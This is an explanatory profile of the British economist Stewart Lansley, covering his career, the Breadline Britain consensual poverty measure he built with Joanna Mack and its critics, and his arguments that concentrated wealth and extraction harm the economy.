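# Stewart Lansley: career and writings on poverty, wealth and inequality

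## Who is Stewart Lansley?

Stewart Lansley is a British economist, journalist and former BBC executive producer who has written about poverty, wealth and inequality for nearly fifty years. His most influential work is *Poor Britain* (1985), in which he and the television producer Joanna Mack set out a new way of counting the poor, based on what the public regards as necessities. Researchers and governments have since used it in Britain, the European Union and other countries, including Japan and South Africa. His later books deal mainly with the rich. Since the mid-2010s he has also written in favour of a basic income and investment funds that citizens would own in common. He is a visiting fellow at the University of Bristol.

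The fullest account of Lansley's career is Andrew Lownie's *Stewart Lansley*, a short profile on his literary agent's website. It gives few dates, but library records, old author notes and newspaper reports fill most of the gaps.

### Research and television

Lansley began as an academic economist. He held research posts at the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, an independent institute in London, and at the Centre for Environmental Studies, which worked on towns and planning. He also taught at the universities of Reading and Brunel. His first book, *Poverty and progress in Britain* (Fiegehen, Lansley and Smith, 1977), came out of the National Institute. It worked out how many low-income households there were between 1953 and 1973, what types of household they were and what they spent their money on. Library catalogues list him as P. S. Lansley for this book.

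Lansley then turned to housing, publishing *Housing and Public Policy* in 1979 and, with Sue Goss, the guide *What Price Housing?*, which had reached its third edition by 1984. In between, he wrote an article for *Oxford Economic Papers* on changes in inequality and poverty in the first half of the 1970s.

By 1983 he was working for London Weekend Television (LWT), the commercial broadcaster that served London at weekends. That summer LWT showed *Breadline Britain*, four programmes that followed seven families and drew on a large survey by the polling company MORI. Sources differ on his role. Lownie lists *Breadline Britain* among the series that Lansley produced, but the author note in Mack and Lansley's *Poor Britain* (1985) lists Mack as producer and director and Lansley as a researcher. Their preface also thanks Su Wilkins for co-researching the series. Andrew Lownie's *Joanna Mack*,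 the agent's profile of her, credits her with initiating and setting up the survey research. The 1985 note is the safer guide to the first series, because Mack and Lansley were writing within two years of the broadcast. The word "producing" may fit the second series better. Lansley and four others wrote the report on that series, *Breadline Britain in the 1990s* (Frayman, Mack and colleagues, 1991).

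He kept writing books through these years. In *Councils in Conflict*, Lansley, Goss and Wolmar (1989) examined the big city councils that the Left controlled in the 1980s and their battles with a Conservative government that wanted to curb their powers. They found both failures and successes, but thought critics had underrated the gains.

Unlike Lansley's other books, *After the Gold Rush* (1994) is about affluence. He wrote it for the twentieth anniversary of the Henley Centre for Forecasting, a research company. *Consumerism 'undermining Western society'* (Nicholson-Lord, 1994), published in the *Independent* on the day the book appeared, reports that Lansley blamed a philosophy of "competitive individualism". In his account, people buy goods such as expensive trainers to set themselves apart, but others catch up, so everybody has to spend again and nobody feels better off. He thought that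 affluence and inequality together also bred crime, and that households then spent part of their gains on protecting themselves from it. He wanted politicians to be candid with voters about the limits of growth through consumption, but did not expect them to be.

Nicholson-Lord's article gives 160-fold as the rise in consumption per head needed for the whole world to reach the average standard of the richer nations within 60 years, with consumption growing at 2 per cent a year. That figure cannot be right, because growth of 2 per cent a year over 60 years multiplies consumption by about 3.3. A 160-fold rise would require the richer nations to have started at nearly fifty times the world average, and the actual gap was much smaller. It is unclear whether the error was Lansley's or the newspaper's.

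Lansley made programmes for the BBC before he joined its staff. He was one of three directors of *Death of Apartheid* (1995), a three-part history of the negotiations that ended white minority rule in South Africa, and was nominated for a documentary Emmy for it. From 1998 to 2008, he was an executive producer in the BBC's current affairs department, according to Battle of Ideas' *Stewart Lansley* page, his speaker biography for a London debating festival. Lownie names two more of his television series, *Kenyon Confronts* and *Food Junkies*. During his last seven years at the BBC, he also edited *5 Live Report*, a weekly investigative radio programme.

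Lownie lists awards from the British Film Institute, the New York TV and Film Festival, Sony and Amnesty, without saying which programmes won them or when. The author note for Lansley and Forrester's *Top Man* (2005) lists him only as a nominee for Emmy and Sony awards. If both are accurate, he won the Sony award in his last three years at the BBC.

### Universities and campaigning groups

Since 2008 Lansley has been a writer with university affiliations. A visiting fellowship is a loose but formal affiliation that a university gives to someone outside its permanent staff, usually for a fixed term and often without pay. The fellow can use the university's libraries, attend its seminars and take some part in a department's research.

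Lansley's main academic affiliation is with the University of Bristol. He was a research fellow at its Townsend Centre for International Poverty Research around the time of his 2011 book, according to his author note in the magazine *Eurozine*. The centre is named after Peter Townsend, the sociologist who wrote *Poverty in the United Kingdom* (1979). Townsend had earlier been one of the people who advised the LWT team on its 1983 questionnaire. Lansley later became a visiting fellow at Bristol's School for Policy Studies, and he still held a Bristol fellowship in 2026. In 2018 he was also a visiting fellow at City University in London.

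His author notes don't describe his duties in these posts, but some of the work was published. In 2015 he and Mack wrote articles about poverty that appear in the press list of PSE UK, a national study of poverty and social exclusion that Bristol led. He is also a Fellow of the Academy of Social Sciences, which chooses its fellows on the recommendation of their peers.

Compass and the Progressive Economy Forum are political organisations, so what Lansley writes for them is advocacy as well as research. He is a research associate at Compass, a pressure group and think tank on the British left that wants progressive parties to work together. Compass published his 2016 report with the economist Howard Reed, *A Universal Basic Income: An Idea Whose Time Has Come?*, and a later one, *Basic Income for All*. He also sits on the council of the Progressive Economy Forum, which began in May 2018 and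 brings together economists and other academics who oppose austerity and want the state to do more in the economy. The Forum's *Stewart Lansley* page lists him alongside Robert Skidelsky, the biographer of John Maynard Keynes; Kate Pickett and Richard Wilkinson, who wrote *The Spirit Level*; and Guy Standing, who has long campaigned for basic income.

Alongside this work, Lansley has written journalism. According to the Independent's *Stewart Lansley* page, he has published in the *New Statesman*, the *Guardian*, the *Observer* and the *Independent* itself. More recently he has written for online magazines, including *openDemocracy*, *Social Europe* and *Brave New Europe*, which in March 2025 published his article on plutocracy under Donald Trump.

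### Books

Published biographies of Lansley give conflicting dates for two of his books. The *Independent* dates *Poor Britain* to 1986, but the book's imprint page gives 1985. The *Independent* also dates *The Cost of Inequality* to 2012, while the note in *Eurozine* gives 2011. The 2012 date goes with a different subtitle, *Why Economic Equality Is Essential for Recovery*, so it probably belongs to a second edition.

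- 1977: *Poverty and Progress in Britain, 1953–73*, with Guy Fiegehen and Anthony Smith. Statistics on low-income households.
- 1979: *Housing and Public Policy*. His first book as sole author.
- 1985: *Poor Britain*, with Joanna Mack. The 1983 survey and the measure of poverty that came out of it.
- Between 1985 and 1989: *Beyond Our Ken*, with Andy Forrester and Robin Pauley. The political battle over the government of London.
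- 1989: *Councils in Conflict*, with Sue Goss and Christian Wolmar. The Left in local government.
- 1994: *After the Gold Rush*. The costs of consumerism.
- 2005: *Top Man*, with Andy Forrester. The first biography of the retailer Philip Green.
- 2006: *Rich Britain*. The growth of very large fortunes.
- Between 2006 and 2011: *Londongrad*, with Mark Hollingsworth. Rich Russians and their money in London.
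- 2011: *The Cost of Inequality*. The economic damage that he attributes to three decades of the super-rich.
- 2015: *Breadline Britain: The Rise of Mass Poverty*, with Joanna Mack. A return to the subject of their first book.
- 2016: *A Sharing Economy*. The case for social wealth funds, which are collectively owned investment funds that spend their returns for the benefit of all citizens.
- 2018: *It's Basic Income*, which he edited with Amy Downes. The international debate over regular cash payments to everyone.
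- By 2023: *The Richer, The Poorer*. Two hundred years of wealth and poverty in Britain.

The dates for *Beyond Our Ken* and *Londongrad* are approximate, based on where the books appear in two lists that otherwise run in order of publication. One is the page of earlier titles that Lansley and Forrester printed in *Top Man*, and the other is in Lownie's profile. *What Price Housing?* is missing from the *Top Man* list, and Lansley seems not to count it among his books.

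In May 2026, the biographical note to Lansley's *Steering the ship*, an essay for the Progressive Economy Forum, announced another title, *Planet Plutocracy*, for later that year. There was no sign of it in shops or review pages by early December.

### Income and wealth, poverty and inequality

These books discuss four ideas that are easy to confuse. Income is what a household receives over a period, such as a year's wages, pension or dividends. Wealth is what it owns at a given time, minus its debts. A young surgeon who rents a flat and is still paying off a student loan can have a high income but negative wealth, while a widow on a small pension may own a house worth a million pounds.

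In October 2005 Philip Green took a record dividend of £1.2 billion out of Arcadia, the group that owned Topshop, as The Independent noted in its review, *Top Man, by Stewart Lansley & Andy Forrester*. Winston Fletcher's review, *Oodles of goodwill for a high rolling gambler*, points out that Green had to borrow the cash to pay it. He could just as well have left the money in Arcadia, since the Greens owned the company. The dividend was an enormous income, but it did not in itself make the family any wealthier, because their company's debts grew by as much as they received.

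Poverty and inequality also differ in scope. Poverty concerns the bottom of the distribution, meaning who falls below some minimum standard and by how much, while inequality concerns the gaps across the whole distribution. Suppose a country has five households, with incomes of £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £50,000. The median, or middle, income is £30,000. In Britain the usual test of relative income poverty is an income below 60 per cent of the median, here £18,000, so one household is poor. If the richest household's income rises to £500,000, its share of all income goes from a third to more than four-fifths, but the median does not change and the same household is still the only poor one.

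If all five incomes double, the shares stay the same, and so does relative poverty, because the poverty line doubles too. But if the line is fixed at the old £18,000, nobody is poor any longer. A government and its critics can quote opposite trends in poverty from the same figures, depending on which line they use.

The arithmetic matters especially for Lansley because he treats riches and poverty as connected. The subtitle of *The Richer, The Poorer*, *How Britain Enriched the Few and Failed the Poor*, links the two as cause and effect. The definitions alone don't guarantee that link. In the example, the richest household gained £450,000 a year and the other four lost nothing, so to support his claim Lansley has to show that large fortunes in Britain have come at other people's expense.

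## How did he and Joanna Mack measure poverty?

Mack and Lansley counted people as poor if they could not afford three or more of the things that most of the British public regarded as necessities. Researchers call this a consensual measure. According to PSE UK's *Breadline Britain 1983*, Mack initiated the survey, developed it with Lansley and took advice from Brian Gosschalk of MORI. In *Consensual method*, a later account of the approach, Mack says she wrote the chapter in *Poor Britain* that sets out the theory.

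### The 1983 survey

MORI first held group discussions with people on low and middle incomes. Mack and Lansley then chose 35 items covering food, heating, clothing, housing, household goods, transport and leisure. They left out things that almost everyone had, such as salt, and things that few people would miss, such as pocket calculators. They also left out health care and education, because most people in Britain do not pay for them directly.

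Between 15 and 24 February 1983, interviewers questioned 1,174 people aged 16 and over in their homes, at 80 places across Great Britain. The survey over-sampled deprived areas to reach enough poor households, and MORI weighted the answers to correct for this. Even so, only 206 of the interviewees were poor, so the figures for small groups such as single parents are rough.

Each interviewee sorted cards into two boxes, one for items that were "necessary, and which all adults should be able to afford" and one for items that were desirable but not necessary. An item counted as a necessity if more than half the sample put it in the first box. Twenty-six items did. Heating had the most support, at 97 per cent, and a television narrowly qualified with 51 per cent. A "best outfit" (48 per cent), a telephone (43) and a car (22) did not qualify.

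The same people then sorted the cards again, into four boxes based on how they lived: things they had and couldn't do without, things they had but could do without, things they didn't have and didn't want, and things they didn't have and couldn't afford. Only the last box counted towards poverty. Mack and Lansley defined poverty as "an enforced lack of socially perceived necessities".

Before counting, Mack and Lansley dropped four of the 26 necessities. Being unable to afford public transport, a self-contained home or a garden had no clear statistical link with income, and hardly anyone lacked a television because they couldn't afford one. Fourteen of the remaining 22 concerned the whole household, four concerned adults and four children. Adults and children therefore each had a list of 18, and could get different scores.

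Take an invented family in 1983, a couple with a son of eight and a daughter of six. They go without six things:

- A telephone, which they cannot afford. This does not count, because the public did not vote it a necessity.
- A garden, which they cannot afford. This does not count either, because it is one of the four dropped items.
- Two hot meals a day for the mother, who answers the questions and prefers one. This is her choice, so it does not count.
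- A week's holiday, which they cannot afford. This counts for the adults and the children.
- New clothes, which they cannot afford, so they buy second-hand. This also counts for everyone.
- A bicycle or other leisure equipment, which they cannot afford. This counts for the children only.

The parents score two and the children score three, so only the children are poor. If the washing machine broke down and the family could not afford another, the parents would be poor too.

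Mack and Lansley estimated that 5 million adults and 2.5 million children across the country were in poverty, together 13.8 per cent of the population. About 2.6 million of them could not afford seven or more necessities.

### Townsend's index and the income line

Peter Townsend had also measured poverty by what people went without. In 1968–69 he surveyed 2,000 households about 60 aspects of their lives, and he chose 12 of these himself to make a deprivation index, including a week's holiday, a refrigerator and a cooked breakfast on most days. A household scored a point for each one it lacked, whatever the reason. In 1981 the economist David Piachaud objected that the index counted people who went without by choice. Two-thirds of the population did not have a regular cooked breakfast, and many of them presumably didn't want one. Piachaud also argued that calling a standard of living "poverty"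 is always a value judgement, and that social scientists should not make it for everyone else.

Mack and Lansley accepted most of this. They let the public choose the items and asked interviewees whether they went without by choice. They also dropped Townsend's final step of looking for an income below which deprivation rose disproportionately. He had put that threshold at about 150 per cent of supplementary benefit, the main means-tested benefit of the time, and estimated that 23 per cent of the population were poor. The economist Meghnad Desai found a similar threshold in the 1983 data. Mack and Lansley used it to judge how high benefits should be, but not to count the poor.

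Relative income poverty is easier to measure, since it requires only a household's income and size, but it does not show how people live. In the 1983 survey, 39 per cent of households in the poorest tenth by income could not afford three or more of the adult necessities and so counted as poor, compared with 25 per cent in the fourth tenth. Mack and Lansley admitted that some of this overlap came from poor-quality income data. But people on the same income can also live very differently. Mack gives the example of households whose incomes have recently risen but which are still paying off old debts or have not yet reached their neighbours' standard of living.

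### Can the public decide what people need?

Townsend did not think public opinion was a sound basis for deciding what counts as a necessity. He wrote of "the indoctrinated quality of our social perceptions", meaning that people's views of what the poor need may reflect the interests of the powerful. Mack and Lansley conceded the risk but argued that necessities are whatever a society has taught its members to expect, so those members are the best judges of them, and certainly better than experts and politicians.

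Mack and Lansley found that 23 of the 26 necessities had majority support in every social class. In their survey, 74 per cent of respondents supported adding a penny in the pound to income tax so that everyone could afford the necessities, but only 34 per cent supported adding five pence.

Other critics accept the vote but dislike the simple majority. McKay (2004), in *Poverty or preference*, found only limited agreement about necessities in two British surveys from 1999. The majority rule fully counts an item with 51 per cent support but excludes one with 49 per cent, so Hallerod (1994), in *A new approach to the direct consensual measurement of poverty*, proposed an index that includes every item and weights each by the share of respondents who consider it a necessity. Mack and Lansley had already argued in *Poor Britain* that any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary and that a straight majority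 is as fair as any.

The choice matters more than that reply suggests, because the poverty count depends heavily on the items with the least public agreement. Dunn and Saunders (2022), in *‘The Rise of Mass Poverty’?*, point out that the necessities with the smallest majorities tend to be the ones that the largest numbers of people cannot afford. In 1983, 6 per cent of the population could not afford heating, but 23 per cent could not afford a holiday, which only 63 per cent had called a necessity.

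### Do people go without by choice?

McKay found that families who could not afford two or more necessities always owned some things that the public considered unnecessary, and often many. These families may have preferred to spend their money on those things, but owning a few of them is weak evidence of that, because the non-necessities in 1983 included a dressing gown.

Mack and Lansley had checked their own data for this problem. Among the richest tenth of households, only 4 per cent chose to go without three or more necessities. Nearly all the people who could not afford three or more were also cutting back on non-necessities. Mack and Lansley judged that about 10 per cent of these people were not in real financial difficulty, and leaving them out would lower the total from 7.5 million to 6.75 million. They also judged that about 15 per cent could have afforded what they lacked if they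 had given up smoking. Leaving out only this group would lower the total to 6.4 million.

They were more worried about missing people who had got used to having little. Tricia, a single mother they interviewed, saved all year to buy her son a £30 bicycle for Christmas. She ate one small meal a day and had dizzy spells, but said she no longer wanted regular food. On the survey cards, that would count as a choice. Among people on low incomes, 24 per cent of pensioners said there were three or more necessities they did not want, against 9 per cent of everyone else. These figures suggest that taking people at their word understates poverty. If Mack and Lansley had counted the necessities that people in the bottom four-tenths of incomes said they did not want, the total in poverty would have risen to 9.7 million.

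### Why three items?

Mack and Lansley gave two reasons for setting the poverty line at three missing necessities. About a quarter of the people who could not afford one or two necessities were in the top half of the income range, whereas very few better-off people lacked three. People who lacked three were also usually cutting back in several parts of their lives. But they said that the threshold was their own judgement and that there was no sharp break between the poor and everyone else. Their estimates of the number of people in poverty ranged from about 6 million to 12 million, depending on their assumptions.

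Mack later made the stronger claim that statistical tests in subsequent studies had found a clear separation between two and three items for every type of household. Dunn and Saunders doubt that there is any such break. In the 2015 book, Lansley and Mack showed that 3.5 per cent of people lacking two necessities felt poor all the time, compared with 24.2 per cent of those lacking three or more. The second group includes people who lacked ten things, which raises its figure. Among those who lacked exactly three, it was 6.8 per cent, and among those who lacked exactly four, 10.8 per cent. Hardship seems to get worse gradually, and a line at two or four would be about as easy to defend as one at three. Moving the line would change the number of people counted as poor a good deal, but Dunn and Saunders found that it made little difference to whether poverty was rising or falling.

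### Did poverty double?

MORI repeated the survey in 1990 for the second television series. The accompanying booklet (Frayman, 1991) lists Mack as series editor and Lansley as producer and director. Academic teams ran the next two surveys, in 1999 and 2012, as studies of poverty and social exclusion. The 2012 survey was by far the largest, with 12,097 people in 5,193 households, and it added Northern Ireland.

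In *Breadline Britain: The Rise of Mass Poverty* (2015), Lansley and Mack used the four surveys to argue that poverty had more than doubled while the economy doubled in size, and they blamed growing inequality. Mack gives slightly different figures, which count households instead of people. The last column of the table shows how many items the public voted on each time, excluding those for children.

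| Year | People lacking three or more necessities | Households lacking three or more | Items put to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 14% | 14% | 29 |
| 1990 | 20% | 21% | 36 |
| 1999 | 24% | 24% | 54 |
| 2012 | 30% | 33% | 46 |

If a poverty standard rises with prosperity, measured poverty can increase even while the poor get better off. Niemietz, who wrote a 2011 report on poverty for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, complained that the usual measures hide a long-term success story. He was mainly criticising the government's income measures, but his complaint also applies to Lansley and Mack's measure. They reviewed his report in *A New Understanding of Poverty* and objected that his own poverty line would slowly fall behind general prosperity. They defended their figures on the same grounds in the Open University's *Why are the harms caused by poverty so ignored?*, where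 they agreed that the poor owned more consumer goods than in the early 1980s but thought them "less a part of the society in which they live".

That defence is fair if the public raised the standard, but Dunn and Saunders argue that the public hardly did, and that the researchers changed the list. By 2012, only two items that earlier respondents had rejected had become necessities: a telephone, and a computer with internet access for children's homework. Many more, including the annual holiday, had stopped being necessities. The researchers also kept adding items that people would probably have called necessities all along. Fresh fruit and vegetables first appeared in 1990, when 88 per cent of respondents called them a necessity, and curtains first appeared in 2012. Lansley and Mack said that new items reflected new priorities, and that they had dropped others, such as an indoor toilet, because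 almost everyone now had one. But on average 2.8 per cent of people could not afford each adult necessity that was dropped, compared with 9.5 per cent for each new one. When Dunn and Saunders used only the adult items that appeared in 1983, 1999 and 2012, the poverty rate fell by 57 per cent between the first survey and the last.

The doubling is therefore not a reliable finding. The 57 per cent fall is not conclusive either, because nobody asked in 1983 about things such as regular savings, which 32 per cent of households could not afford in 2012. Answers to the questions that stayed the same suggest that life got easier for the poor until the 1990s and then harder. PSE UK's *Going backwards* reports that 5 per cent of households could not afford to heat their homes in 1983, 3 per cent in 1999 and 9 per cent in 2012. The share of adults who could not afford meat, fish or a vegetarian equivalent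 every other day was 8, 2 and 5 per cent in the same years. Most of Dunn and Saunders's own like-for-like figures also rose after 1999.

### Official statistics and the two-child limit

Governments took up the method despite these arguments. By 2017, deprivation questions of this kind appeared in Britain's official measure of child poverty, the European Union's survey of income and living conditions, and United Nations guidance on measuring poverty. Ireland had used information on necessities to track its anti-poverty strategy. Researchers elsewhere have adapted the list to local conditions. In South Africa in 2006, for example, the public judged burglar bars a necessity.

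Lansley still uses income figures when he writes about current policy. In October 2025 the government was considering ending the two-child limit, which stops most families from claiming extra means-tested support for a third or later child. In *Tackling poverty needs a radically different economic model*, an article for the website Labour Hub, Lansley supported ending the limit but thought the effect would be modest. According to official figures, 4.5 million children, almost a third, were in relative income poverty in 2024. Scrapping the limit completely would lift about half a million of them out of poverty and leave 28 per cent of children poor, more than double the low point of the 1970s.

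He also looked at how far below the poverty line poor households were. The average gap had grown from around 23 per cent in the 1990s to around 30 per cent, or £6,200 a year for a couple with two children. Lansley did not think changes to benefits could close a gap of that size unless the economy's rewards were also shared out differently.

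## Why does he argue that concentrated wealth harms the economy?

Lansley argues that many large fortunes come from taking a bigger share of what the economy already produces, and that this leaves households short of money to spend and firms short of productive investment. In 2006 he asked whether Britain's new rich had earned their money. After the 2008 crash, he argued that inequality had caused it. In his recent work, he also blames the pursuit of private fortunes for Britain's slow growth.

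### Were the new fortunes earned?

Lansley summarised his book *Rich Britain* (2006) in an article for The Independent, *The rich get richer in poor old Britain*. According to official figures, the richest 1 per cent owned 17 per cent of the country's wealth in 1989, the lowest share on record, and 23 per cent by 2002. The number of billionaires had more than tripled since 1990. Lansley disputed claims by supporters of the boom that Britain was becoming more meritocratic, that exceptional entrepreneurs were behind the new wealth and that it harmed nobody.

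He found that most of the very rich still came from fairly privileged families. Some, such as the inventor James Dyson, had created products and jobs, but many others had made their money from takeovers and share dealing, which mostly move existing wealth around. He was most critical of company bosses. The typical FTSE 100 chief executive had earned 25 times the average worker's pay in the mid-1980s and now earned close to 120 times. Researchers at Manchester University had found that top pay was rising far faster than profits or the return on capital. At Jarvis, executives received bonuses of £807,000 although the share price had fallen from 566p to 9.5p.

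He also used Philip Green's £1.2 billion dividend to show who loses from such deals. Arcadia could set the interest on the loan against its profits, which cut its corporation tax. The family's companies in effect belonged to Green's wife, who lived in Monaco, and Lansley estimated that this saved the family close to £500 million in tax over three years. All of this was legal, but other taxpayers had to make up the difference.

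Terence Kealey, vice-chancellor of Buckingham University, attacked the book in Times Higher Education's *It's more than all right for some* (2006). He argued that asset-stripping is one way markets promote efficiency. Someone who breaks up a badly run company may free its buildings and staff for better uses, and so can get rich without inventing anything while making the economy more productive. Lansley's examples show that some deals did not work like this, but not how common such deals were.

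Kealey conceded the point about boardroom pay but wanted better corporate governance, not higher taxes. He also agreed that social mobility was low. Eight of the ten richest landowning families of 1880 were still on the *Sunday Times* Rich List in 2005. Heath (2006) disagreed in the *Spectator*, calling the wealthy "more socially mobile than at any time in history".

### From low wages to a crash

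*The Cost of Inequality* (2011) made the bigger claim that inequality had caused both the Great Depression and the 2008 crash. Lansley had already set out the argument in *Inequality, austerity and the crash* (2010), mainly with British figures.

Lansley's argument begins with the wage share, the part of national income paid to workers. In Britain this stayed between 58 and 60 per cent until the early 1970s, peaked at 64.5 per cent in 1975 and had fallen to 53.2 per cent by 2008. Lansley blamed the fall mainly on weaker unions, the deregulation of finance and companies' pursuit of a higher share price, and to a lesser extent on new technology and globalisation. Low and middle earners bore nearly all of the loss. Between 1978 and 2008, real earnings doubled for men near the top, but rose by 56 per cent for those in the middle and 27 per cent for those near the bottom.

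Lower wages then weaken demand, because the rich spend a smaller share of any extra income than workers do. Suppose £1,000 a year moves from a household that would have spent £900 of it to one that spends only £400. Shops and other firms lose £500 of sales, unless somebody else spends or invests more.

Lansley argued that household debt filled this gap. Personal debt in Britain rose from 45 per cent of income in 1980 to 91 per cent in 1997 and 157 per cent in 2007. He argued that governments allowed the lending to grow because the economy would have stalled without it.

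Meanwhile, the money that no longer went to wages built up as company profits and private fortunes. Its owners wanted quick returns, so most of it went into property, takeovers, commodities and hedge funds. In 2007 banks put about £50 billion into manufacturing and close to £800 billion into property and financial deals. This pushed up asset prices, which attracted more money, until the bubbles burst. Regulation did little to prevent this, because the financial elite had also used its wealth to lobby for weak rules.

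Economists had made versions of this argument before. *The Equality Question* (2022), Lansley's pamphlet for the Fabian Society, traces it to John Hobson, who blamed the depression of the 1870s on too much saving by the rich. It also cites Marriner Eccles, who ran the US Federal Reserve from 1934 to 1948. Eccles compared the 1920s to a poker game in which a few players had won most of the chips and the others could stay in only by borrowing. But the idea had little official support after 2008. In the RSA's *Inequality the real cause of the crisis* (2011), Lansley pointed out that the American inquiry into the crash had published a 662-page report that never mentioned inequality.

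### Does the evidence support the chain?

The fall in the wage share looks largest when measured from its peak in 1975, when profits were unusually low. Measured that way, workers lost about 11 per cent of national income, but compared with the 1950s and 1960s they lost only five to seven per cent. Lansley also calculated that real wages grew by 1.6 per cent a year between 1980 and 2007, while productivity grew by 1.9 per cent. By 2007, wages were therefore about 8 per cent lower than if they had kept pace with productivity. This loss is real, but it seems too small to explain why debt more than tripled relative to income.

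The timing also fits poorly with the idea that low pay drove borrowing. The wage share reached its post-war low in 1996 and was at about the same level in 2008, yet household debt rose fastest after 1997. Families may have coped with low pay for years before they borrowed, but rising house prices and easier mortgages probably mattered too. Lansley himself says people borrowed to buy homes as well as to pay for everyday living.

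American research better supports the link between concentrated wealth and debt. In *Inequality, Leverage, and Crises* (2015), Kumhof, Rancière and Winant built a model in which the rich lend their growing incomes to everyone else until a crisis becomes likely. The model matched the main trends in the United States in the decades before 2008. In *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (2020), Mian, Straub and Sufi found that the top 1 per cent of Americans had saved much more since the 1980s, and that this extra saving was accompanied by more borrowing by other households, not by more investment.

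But the pattern does not seem to be general. In *Does Inequality Lead to a Financial Crisis?* (2012), Bordo and Meissner studied 14 advanced countries between 1920 and 2000. Rapid credit growth made a banking crisis more likely. Low interest rates and economic expansions led to such growth, but a rising income share at the top did not. Inequality may therefore have contributed to the American crash without being a reliable cause of crashes elsewhere. This conclusion is much weaker than Lansley's claim that inequality has a "natural economic limit" beyond which economies implode.

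His count of recessions does not show that such a limit exists either. He contrasts three deep recessions in Britain after 1980 with a single shallow one in the 25 years of what he calls "welfare capitalism". The comparison leaves out the recession of 1973–75, which came when the wage share was at or near its peak.

Two otherwise favourable reviewers questioned whether inequality was the cause. Sage, in *Book review*, thought Lansley had really described a system of lightly regulated finance and high debt that produced inequality. The Times Higher Education reviewer (*The Cost of Inequality*, 2011) also blamed much of the trouble on financial deregulation, and complained that Lansley relied too often on newspaper quotations or references to other books, some of them his own. But the reviewer valued his argument that finance had crowded out other industries, since few engineers would work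 for Dyson if the City paid four times as much.

If deregulation caused both the inequality and the crash, higher taxes on the rich would not by themselves have prevented the crash. Stricter limits on lending might have prevented it, even if incomes had stayed just as unequal.

### What does the 200-year history add?

In *The Richer, The Poorer* (2021), Lansley argued that the period since 1980 was a return to normal. Basic Income Earth Network's *New book on income inequality in the UK features basic income* (2022) describes the book as a history of a "high-inequality, high-poverty" cycle that Britain broke only briefly, after the Second World War.

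The Fabian pamphlet divides this history into three periods. Inequality and poverty were high until 1939, and in 1901 the richest 1 per cent owned an estimated 70 per cent of all private property. After 1945 Clement Attlee's Labour government brought in a fuller system of social security, a free health service and more progressive taxes, and the gaps narrowed for about a generation. They widened again from the early 1980s. In 1977 the richest tenth had about the same total income as the poorest 40 per cent, but by 2020 it had one and a half times as much.

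Lansley uses this history to argue against the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that inequality first rises and then falls as a country gets richer. Britain has kept getting richer since 1980, but inequality has gone back up. Lansley concludes that income distribution depends on who holds power, and that governments can change it.

The history gives less support to his claim that inequality damages growth, since Victorian Britain was extremely unequal and became one of the world's leading economies. Lansley accepts that the poorest now live far better than they did then, and gives capitalist innovation part of the credit. He objects that workers waited too long for their share of the gains and suffered more than necessary. That is a strong criticism of how the Victorians shared out their wealth, but it does not show that a more equal Britain would have grown faster.

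The comparison also rests on a single period of low inequality, which had other advantages. Kealey had already objected in 2006 that growth was fast between 1945 and 1979 because countries wrecked by the war were catching up with America. This explains Germany and Japan better than Britain, which suffered less damage, but it is a reason to doubt that equality alone caused the growth.

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Sloman (2022), in *Book review*, praised its precision and called it a "distinctively social democratic view of modern British history". Shildrick (2022), writing on the publisher's blog, thought it showed clearly that the rich depend on the poor to make their money. Phipps (2022), in *Inequality is the problem*, also stressed the link between poverty and how society shares its wealth. The reviewer for the blog Cost of Living found the evidence convincing but doubted that it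 would change anything. Although the book contains more than 400 pages of facts, Lansley himself quotes people who say that facts don't bring about change.

### Wealth creation and wealth extraction

Lansley uses "extraction" to mean getting rich at other people's expense by taking a larger share of existing value without adding to it. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had already distinguished in 1896 between people's efforts to produce goods and their efforts to appropriate goods that others have produced. The chapter "The good, the bad and the ugly" in *The Richer, The Poorer* also borrows from Branko Milanović, a former World Bank economist who distinguishes between "good" and "bad" inequality.

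Lansley defines "good" and "bad" wealth most fully in *Wealth Accumulation*, a digest of his 2024 article for the *Political Quarterly*. Good wealth creates new value by adding to the country's real assets and resources, and at least part of the gain reaches the rest of society. Bad wealth adds nothing to these resources or depletes them. He cites Richard Arkwright, who invented a water-powered spinning machine, as one example of someone who contributed to shared success. Bad wealth includes profits from rigged markets and from takeovers that load a company with debt.

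The definition of good wealth requires someone both to create value and to share it. An inventor who develops a useful machine but keeps almost all the profit would meet the first requirement and might fail the second.

Thames Water, London's privatised water company, is the most detailed case in the pamphlet *Steering the ship* (2026). The Australian investment company Macquarie owned it from 2006 to 2017. Lansley, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Macquarie took £2.7 billion in dividends over those years. Meanwhile the pension deficit grew from £18 million to £380 million and the debt from £3.4 billion to £10.8 billion. (The pamphlet prints the debt in dollars, apparently by mistake.) By mid-2024 Thames Water was close to bankruptcy because too little cash was coming in to meet its debt payments.

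Lansley counts this as extraction because the owners took out large sums while the company became weaker. Households in London cannot switch to another water company, so they pay the interest on the debt through their bills. But the debt grew by £7.4 billion, nearly three times the dividends, and any of it that paid for new pipes and treatment works added to the country's assets. Lansley does not report how much Thames Water invested, or what dividend would have been reasonable for an owner that had risked its own money. His figures are good evidence that Macquarie took too much, but they don't show how much of it was excessive. Other owners also held the company for seven years before it nearly collapsed in 2024.

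The French economist Thomas Piketty has criticised ranking fortunes as good or bad, because he thinks the judgements risk being arbitrary. Lansley accepts that any ranking will be crude, but says governments need one to decide which kinds of business to encourage. He would mark a company down for overexploiting natural resources, moving its gains offshore, failing to build better infrastructure or hiding what it does. These tests are workable for a single company, but they don't yield an estimate of how much of Britain's wealth comes from extraction. Lansley says only that extraction accounts for a "significant proportion" of the recent increase. He would break up the largest fortunes in any case, because he thinks even well-earned ones give their owners too much power over politics and the economy.

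### The figures in *Steering the ship*

*Steering the ship* is mainly about slow growth. Lansley argues that when wealth is concentrated, the economy produces more of what the rich want, such as private jets and luxury London flats that stand empty for most of the year. Building these flats uses land and builders that could have provided affordable homes. He argues that extraction also uses up skilled labour, for example in the tax avoidance industry.

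One reason Lansley gives is that the public share of Britain's wealth has fallen from 28 per cent in 1980 to 13 per cent, which he blames on privatisation. His source is *Global Wealth Accumulation and Ownership Patterns, 1800-2025* (Bauluz, Brassac, Piketty and colleagues, 2025), which defines public wealth as what the state owns minus what it owes. Lansley also says that the British state now owes more than it owns, which would make its share negative under that definition, so the 13 per cent presumably counts public assets before debts.

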